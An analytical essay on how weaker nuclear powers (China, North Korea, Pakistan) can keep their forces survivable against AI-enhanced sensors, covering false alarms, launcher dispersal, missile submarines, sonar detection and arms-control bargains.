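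Petrov could not have ordered a launch, so several other people would have had to make mistakes before the alarm led to war. But the alarm came during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. The argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack depended on the size of the Soviet arsenal. An attacker hoping to destroy ten North Korean missiles in a few known garrisons might begin with five.

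A false alarm is easiest to dismiss in peacetime. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and detects 99 percent of real attacks. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a particular day to 5 percent and the false-alarm rate stays the same, an alarm that day has about a 95 percent chance of being real. Leaders would have good reason to believe it, even though about one such alarm in twenty would be false.

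American insiders have criticised launch on warning for decades because it risks an accidental launch, according to the National Security Archive's records, but successive presidents have kept the option.

### Would AI make false alarms rarer?

Some Chinese experts think exposure pushes states to launch on warning. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2022 article by an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgements. A program could learn to recognise the reflections, forest fires and satellite launches that have caused false alarms before. It could also work faster than people, leaving leaders more time to decide.

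AI could also weaken the main safeguard against error, which is to require two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack independently. In 1983 the satellites raised the alarm but the radars did not confirm it. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese researchers are more interested in having software combine data from all sensors into a single assessment. An officer who sees only that assessment may not be able to tell whether radar confirmed the attack or the program inferred it from satellite data.

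The difference could be very large. If a satellite system and a radar system each give one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the two will overlap about once in 26,000 years. If a program that combines their data wrongly turned one in a hundred of those alarms into a confident report of an attack, it would produce a false report about once in 50 years.

Richter and Tom conclude that China probably doesn't require two independent confirmations of an attack. This is a bold inference from technical articles, which would naturally discuss algorithms rather than launch rules, and Richter and Tom admit that it is hard to judge with confidence. The same radars and satellites would let China's leaders require separate confirmation if they wanted it.

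Chinese priorities give some cause for concern. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real event, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. A state that fears a disarming strike has reason to worry more about missing an attack. Tuning a program to miss fewer attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms.

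Warning programs also lack data from a large nuclear attack, because nobody has recorded one. Developers can train them on missile tests, space launches and simulations, but the programs' confidence estimates would be least reliable in a real attack, when leaders would most need them.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that China's white paper a year later returned to a broader phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems". Even a firm promise of human control would help little if the person had one minute to decide and only the program's assessment to rely on.

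### Attacks that set off no alarm

Warning satellites detect ballistic missiles by the bright flame of their engines. Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft give off far less heat, and their flight paths are harder to predict. These weapons could destroy launchers, radars or command posts before anyone detected an attack. Richter and Tom find that Chinese military writings treat detecting such weapons as a job for air and missile defence, not as a trigger for nuclear retaliation.

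Even if China detected a cruise missile in flight, it could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear, so it would have to decide at once whether its no-first-use pledge still applied.

A slow conventional campaign would be even harder to answer by launching on warning. If the United States destroyed two or three mobile launchers a day as part of a wider war over Taiwan, China might never decide that saving the next one was worth a nuclear war. It could lose most of its mobile force without receiving the kind of warning that the new satellites provide. Its inland silos are safer from such a campaign because they are out of range of cruise missiles.

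Conventional strikes could also damage the warning system. Two of the five radar sites on Cheng's list are in the coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Shandong, where American missiles could reach them early in a war. Losing them would leave China with fewer radars to check a satellite alarm when its leaders would be most inclined to believe one.

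## Can weaker powers disperse, go to sea or bargain for restraint?

A government has less need to launch on warning if its weapons can survive an attack. It might protect them by driving its launchers out of their garrisons or by putting missiles on submarines. It might also persuade the stronger side to limit the sensors, missiles and defences that threaten its weapons.

### What changes when the launchers leave?

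Dispersal helps launchers survive even against good sensors, because the attacker has to find and destroy each one separately. Suppose a country keeps twenty launchers in four garrisons, and its rival has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each garrison and everything in it. The chance that no launcher survives is about 81 percent. If the launchers get out in time and the rival has an independent 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that none survives falls to about 1 percent.

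The launchers have to leave early. If a garrison holds five launchers and can send one out every ten minutes, the last leaves after 40 minutes, but an intercontinental missile takes about 30 to arrive. Pakistan has far less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan would have to disperse its launchers on strategic warning, before any missile flew.

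Crews must either fit the warheads before they leave or collect them later, perhaps under attack. China and Pakistan store their warheads separately, so both would give up an important safeguard if they sent out missiles with warheads fitted. India may already have shortened this step. Su and colleagues report that some analysts think India can keep warheads fitted to its Agni missiles because it seals the missiles in canisters.

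Once a crew has a complete weapon in the field, the government has to trust either the crew or a lock on the warhead to prevent an unauthorised launch. An electronic lock that opens only with a code from the capital will also block an authorised launch if an attack destroys the capital or cuts the link to the crew. Leaders who fear this may predelegate launch authority.

Convoys are also easier to find than single vehicles. If each launcher takes six service trucks, as a Chinese DF-21 unit once did, twenty launchers put 140 vehicles on the road. A satellite pass that had a 30 percent chance of recognising each vehicle would have a 92 percent chance of recognising at least one in a convoy of seven, if its errors were independent. The crew could leave the trucks behind, but it would soon run short of fuel and rest. The crew may also have to use its radio when it is away from the garrison's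 buried cables.

The rival may take all this for preparation to attack. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation is weak evidence, but the same mistake would be easy to make about a column of armed nuclear missiles.

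### Crisis dispersal or permanent patrols?

A country could avoid the dangerous rush by keeping some launchers on the road all the time. Suppose six of the twenty are always out, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one. Even if a surprise attack destroys every garrison, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one launcher survives. Patrols also give the rival less reason for alarm in a crisis, because armed launchers on the road are routine.

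Permanent patrols expose launchers to accidents and theft. Six launchers on permanent patrol spend 2,190 launcher-days a year outside their garrisons. A country that sends out all twenty of its launchers for ten days once every five years averages 40 launcher-days a year. Permanent patrols therefore create about 55 times as many opportunities for a crash, robbery or mutiny. For Pakistan, where militants have attacked military bases, this may be a worse danger than an Indian first strike.

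Patrols also give the rival years of pictures and radio intercepts that it can use to train its recognition programs. Crews reveal less if they stay in their garrisons until a crisis, but they also get less practice. It might work best to patrol some routes and leave others unused in peacetime, although crews would then have to drive the unused routes for the first time in a war.

A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues cite, argued for road-mobile intercontinental missiles because AI and better sensors might one day expose American submarines. The report is one laboratory's work, not a government decision, and American launchers would have to hide from weaker sensors than Chinese launchers do. It still suggests that some specialists who know American technology well don't think mobile launchers are obsolete.

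### What can China's submarines do in 2026?

China has at least six Type 094 submarines, each with twelve tubes for ballistic missiles. On 6 July 2026, one of its submarines fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) announced the launch within about an hour but named neither the submarine nor the missile. Rivals learned from the announcement that the weapon worked, but not the details that would help them plan against it. *China test launches strategic SLBM* (Hill, 2026) reports that several countries in the region condemned the test.

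Outsiders disagree about which missile it was. Kristensen and colleagues report that it was probably a JL-2, the older type, and that it flew more than 7,200 kilometres. Fired from waters near China, a missile with that range could reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam but not the continental United States. *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese military commentator who thought it was the missile China had paraded in September 2025, with a range of probably more than 8,000 kilometres. The distance flown doesn't identify the missile, because a crew can fire a long-range missile on a shorter course.

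The Pentagon believes that China has already replaced the JL-2s on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. If that is right and the July missile was a JL-2, the test showed that a crew could launch but revealed little about the missiles now on patrol. The test also did not show whether the submarine could have hidden from an American one.

China's missile submarines need protected home waters, where Chinese ships, aircraft and mines can keep enemy anti-submarine forces away. China has to choose between waters closer to the United States and deeper ones. The Bohai Sea in the north is about 8,600 kilometres from Seattle, but it averages less than 20 metres deep, too shallow to hide a large submarine. The South China Sea has deep water, but China's main missile-submarine base there, on the island of Hainan, is about 10,900 kilometres from Seattle. American estimates put the range of China's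 JL-3 submarine-launched missile at about 10,000 kilometres. A submarine near Hainan could threaten Alaska and Hawaii, but it would have to sail towards the open Pacific, past American and Japanese forces, before its missiles could reach the US mainland.

China's submarines are noisy, which makes that voyage dangerous, so CSIS almost entirely excluded them from its count of surviving forces. China is developing a successor, the Type 096, that should be quieter, but a new class takes years to build, and crews need even longer to learn to operate it.

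Submarines also concentrate the risk. If China had two at sea with 24 missiles between them, an attacker with an independent 70 percent chance of sinking each would have a 49 percent chance of destroying all 24 missiles. The attacker would need about a 97 percent chance of destroying each of 24 separate launchers on land to have the same chance of destroying them all.

A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, so China must give up separate storage for them at sea. Cheng estimates that about 24 Chinese warheads are on their missiles in peacetime, which happens to be the number two Type 094 submarines would carry with one warhead per missile. The crew also needs a way to receive orders, but ordinary radio doesn't reach a submerged submarine, and the very-low-frequency transmitters that do are large, fixed targets. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what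 to do if the government is destroyed. The Chinese Communist Party seems very unlikely to give its officers that much discretion.

### Could AI make the sea transparent?

Water hides a submarine far better than trees hide a launcher. Because seawater conducts electricity, it absorbs radar waves within centimetres, so the radar satellites that monitor roads can't detect a submarine at depth. A blue-green laser might reach a hundred metres or so in very clear water but much less near a muddy coast. A submarine's steel distorts the earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a magnetic sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect it only ten times as far away, even if nothing else disturbed the reading.

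That leaves sound as the main way to search a large area. A submarine's pumps, gears and propeller all make noise. Making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts its sound power to a hundredth, so if sound spreads evenly in all directions, a listener has to come ten times closer to detect it.

Suppose an underwater microphone can hear a noisy submarine 50 kilometres away. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. The number of microphones needed to cover it, ignoring gaps and overlaps, depends heavily on how quiet the submarine is:

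| Submarine and listener | Range in kilometres | Microphones needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy submarine | 50 | about 450 |
| Submarine 20 decibels quieter | 5 | about 45,000 |
| Quieter submarine, with software that detects signals 6 decibels weaker | 10 | about 11,000 |

Machine learning could help in the last row by separating a submarine's faint, regular sounds from the noise of ships, shrimp and rain. Even a fourfold reduction would leave 11,000 microphones that need power, repairs and a way to report what they hear. Software also can't recover a signal that has disappeared entirely into the noise. By a standard approximation, a listener needs to listen sixteen times as long to gain 6 decibels, and the submarine moves in the meantime.

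Real oceans are less orderly than this calculation assumes. Layers of warm and cold water bend sound, carrying it hundreds of kilometres in some places and leaving silent zones in others. An AI model of the currents could help both hunters choose where to listen and submarine captains choose where to hide.

The attacker has the best chance of finding a submarine near its harbour. Satellites can often show which submarines have left port, and a hunter waiting outside has only a small area to search. Underwater drones could make such an ambush cheaper than it was when American submarines waited for Soviet ones. But the power a vessel needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed to keep up drains its battery about eight times as fast, whereas a nuclear-powered submarine can run for months. To keep following the submarine, the attacker would need many drones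 and reliable handovers between them.

Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI systems able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines would erode confidence in retaliation. The article doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. A British House of Lords committee raised a similar concern in 2023. Britain has more reason than most to worry because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

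Nuclear weapons on quiet submarines in the open ocean will probably remain the hardest to find. But China's present submarines were vulnerable before anyone applied machine learning to sonar, so AI mainly makes that weakness easier to exploit.

### Can North Korea and Pakistan hide at sea?

North Korea has fired several missiles from under water, but its fleet is far from a dependable deterrent. In 2023 it launched the Hero Kim Kun Ok, an old Soviet-type submarine rebuilt with ten missile tubes. The submarine runs on batteries, and to recharge them it must run noisy diesel engines and raise an air mast that radar can detect. It could threaten South Korea and Japan from coastal waters, but it would have to cross much of the Pacific to threaten an American city.

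In 2025 North Korean state media showed the hull of a larger, nuclear-powered submarine under construction. It wouldn't need to surface for air, but the country's first nuclear-powered submarine is likely to be loud, and South Korea, Japan and the United States would be listening for it outside a handful of ports. North Korea has material for perhaps 90 warheads, so putting ten of them in one hull would be a large risk.

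Pakistan has tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of about 450 kilometres. It could reach Mumbai but not Delhi from the Arabian Sea. Pakistan is also buying eight diesel-electric submarines from China, which is faster than designing its own. India's navy is much worse than America's at hunting submarines, so Pakistan has a better chance of hiding at sea than North Korea has. But Pakistan would have to put complete nuclear weapons on board, far from the officers who now control the separate parts.

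### Why is inspection so hard to accept?

The third option is to bargain with the stronger side to threaten less. An agreement usually needs inspection, and inspection reveals what opacity hides. In a chapter on transparency, Wu holds that exact numbers and storage sites help a rival plan a disarming strike, while the rough size of an arsenal doesn't. By that test, China could accept a cap on its total number of warheads. But inspectors couldn't confirm that China was keeping to the cap without searching every tunnel where it might have put extra warheads.

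Confirming that declared weapons exist is much easier than proving that no others do. China could hand over an encrypted list of its launchers' positions and later decode a few entries that the United States chose. Inspectors would visit those launchers, which could drive away afterwards. This arrangement would suit a weaker state, since a rival that has seen some of its weapons can't dismiss them as a bluff. But it would not detect launchers missing from the list, which are the ones American negotiators would worry about.

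Inspectors could instead monitor the plants that make plutonium and enriched uranium. That would limit the arsenal's growth without revealing where the missiles are. But even this would be a large concession for North Korea, because outsiders don't know how many enrichment plants it has.

China's past behaviour suggests that it will join agreements that don't affect its missile bases. Fan Jishe recounts, in a chapter of the same Carnegie Endowment volume as Wu's, that China's official newspaper attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s as part of a "joint anti-China conspiracy". After 1979, when its neighbourhood was safer and it had an economy to build, China joined that treaty and was among the first to sign the ban on nuclear tests, neither of which required it to show its launchers to anyone.

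Few governments are offering China a treaty that it would want. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives an obvious reason for Chinese reluctance, which is that China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It may also be true, as Feng (2026) suspects in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, that Beijing uses the promise of talks to extract concessions.

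### Should Washington admit that it is vulnerable?

Chinese experts have long asked the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country accepts that the other could destroy its cities in retaliation. This would be simpler than a treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* explains that they see it as a necessary first step because it would assure Beijing that Washington isn't trying to cancel China's deterrent. The Obama administration promised to maintain strategic stability with China but avoided the words "mutual vulnerability".

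Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States and China will both have the resources to keep each other's societies vulnerable for the foreseeable future. If so, Washington would only be admitting a fact by acknowledging mutual vulnerability, but doing so could still help. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), Chinese authors say that mutual vulnerability has allowed China to keep its no-first-use policy. Officials in Beijing who want to keep the policy would have a better argument if Washington openly accepted that vulnerability.

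American allies are the main obstacle. Some fear that if the United States admits its own cities are exposed, it will hesitate to defend theirs, and China will feel freer to attack with conventional forces. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how Washington looked for ways to reduce its vulnerability during the Cold War, partly to make its promises to allies believable. An ally that stopped believing those promises might want its own nuclear weapons.

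Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, rejects mutual vulnerability altogether. He argues that any two of the United States, Russia and China could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third, and recommends more strike options and missile defences. The argument has some force for silos and bomber bases, but much less for American submarines, because combining forces doesn't help two attackers if neither can find them.

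A larger weakness of acknowledgement is that it would leave every American sensor and missile in place. In 1972 the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers open to retaliation by strictly limiting their missile defences. In 1985, while the treaty was still in force, Reagan ordered the programme to make Soviet mobile missiles vulnerable. A state that fears a disarming strike would be unwise to change its forces because of a statement that the next president could withdraw.

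Zhao doesn't expect an agreement soon either. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* argues that reducing the danger depends less on treaties than on each government matching its policies to its stated aim of preventing nuclear war. It attributes much of the trouble to the two sides judging aggression differently. Chinese analysts ask whether a state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war, and they see American policy as dangerous on both counts. American officials see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces and worry more about an unexplained Chinese buildup.

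Zhao proposes that each side examine how its plans look from the other capital and take limited steps in transparency, signalling and restraint. Governments could start at once, without inspectors. But the disagreement is only partly a misunderstanding. American planners who want to limit damage from a Chinese attack aim to destroy the weapons that China counts on, so explaining the plan more clearly wouldn't make it less threatening.

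### What would a limit on missile defence buy?

A cap on interceptors would give China a known number to plan against. Against 64 interceptors that always worked, fired four at each warhead, China would need 36 surviving warheads to land twenty, and a cap would keep that requirement fixed. Against a hundred times as many interceptors, it would need 1,620. APLN's *Existential Need for Reducing US-China Nuclear Tensions* reports that Chinese analysts see Golden Dome as a reason to keep expanding their country's forces, so a credible cap might slow the buildup.

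Satellites can count interceptor silos on land. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to tell from other satellites, though nobody could launch thousands of them in secret. Politics is a bigger obstacle to a cap on interceptors than verification, because Trump has promised a defence against major powers and a cap would mean abandoning it.

North Korea would gain little from a negotiated limit on American interceptors, because Washington would probably insist on keeping at least sixty-four. That is enough to fire six at each of North Korea's ten or so intercontinental missiles.

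### How could anyone verify a promise not to look?

A limit on tracking would address the central problem for states that rely on opacity, but it would also reverse a principle of arms control. American and Soviet treaties protected spying from space by forbidding each side to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance. A ban on watching mobile missiles would remove the means of verifying most other promises.

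According to a 2018 Tsinghua University study quoted by Su and colleagues, China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate. Limiting this technology is difficult because most of it has other uses. A radar satellite that follows missile launchers also follows tanks and ships. A rival can count the satellites but can't see what the software does with their data. A program that counts lorries for a traffic survey can be trained to recognise launchers and copied in seconds, so inspectors who found no such program in one laboratory still wouldn't know whether another had one.

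Limits on behaviour at sea may be easier to check. Suppose the United States promised to keep its attack submarines out of one Chinese patrol area. If China had only a 10 percent chance of detecting each intrusion, and American submarines entered once a month, China would have a 72 percent chance of catching at least one in a year, so routine cheating would be risky. But China would have a 90 percent chance of missing a single intrusion at the start of a war, the one it would most need to detect. Naming the area would also show the United States where to look for Chinese submarines.

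The two sides could instead limit the weapons that can hit a mobile launcher once it has been tracked. The United States might promise not to develop nuclear missiles that can be retargeted in flight. Radar could observe some tests of such a missile, so the promise would be partly verifiable. A launcher that moved after a missile was fired at it would then stay hard to hit, even if a satellite was watching it. The promise would offer less protection against aircraft and conventional missiles, which can already change targets.

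Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states begin by identifying which features of AI systems they find destabilising. That is sensible, but the talks so far have mostly concerned human control. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed a 2024 document that calls for people to stay in control of nuclear decisions. India, Israel, North Korea and Russia have no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than others in either field. Human control may be the easiest to agree on because it doesn't require states to give up any sensors. An AI program could still find all of North Korea's launchers, provided that a president personally gave the order to attack.

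### Would advance notice help?

Notifying a rival of exercises requires less and can start sooner. A government could give the dates and general area of an exercise in which launchers will leave their garrisons, without giving their routes. The rival would be less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack. But it would also know when to point its satellites, so the government would have to avoid using its best wartime routes in the exercise.

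India and Pakistan show that bitter rivals can bargain for restraint. They give each other notice of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, and every January they exchange lists of nuclear installations that they have promised not to attack. The lists cover sites such as reactors but not missile garrisons. The test agreement leaves out cruise missiles, including the BrahMos that India fired in May 2025.

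Giving notice of a dispersal works worst in a real crisis. A government that announces one tells its rival that the time to strike is running out. If it has announced every exercise for years and then disperses without notice, the lack of an announcement will alarm the rival.

### Which option suits which country?

| | China | North Korea | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Cheap; hours to days; sensors may find convoys, and rivals may misread them | Cheap; hours; few roads, and rivals minutes away | Cheap; slower if crews must assemble warheads; theft and loss of control |
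| Submarines | Expensive; ten years or more for a quiet fleet; many missiles in each hull | Very expensive for its economy; ten years or more; easy to follow from port | Expensive; several years with Chinese-built hulls; complete weapons at sea |
| Restraint | Little money; a statement in days, a treaty in years; Washington could reverse it | Little money; no offer in sight; inspection could expose a small force | Little money; some notification already in place; India also arms against China |

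China has the resources to combine dispersal, submarines and bargaining. Its best immediate step is probably to practise dispersal more often, since it has the space, while it builds quieter submarines. It also has the most to offer in return for American restraint, because Washington wants to slow China's buildup.

Pakistan should be slower to disperse its weapons by road. India, its main rival, has weaker sensors than the United States, so the extra protection is worth less, and the risk of losing a weapon to militants is higher. Pakistan would give up almost nothing by widening notification to cover cruise missiles and exercises. Further restraint is harder to arrange because India won't limit missiles and satellites that it also wants for use against China.

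North Korea has the fewest choices. A submarine fleet would take up scarce warheads, and the United States wants the country to give up its arsenal rather than feel more secure about it. North Korea will probably keep relying on tunnels and early dispersal, although South Korea plans to strike as soon as it sees the launchers preparing to fire.
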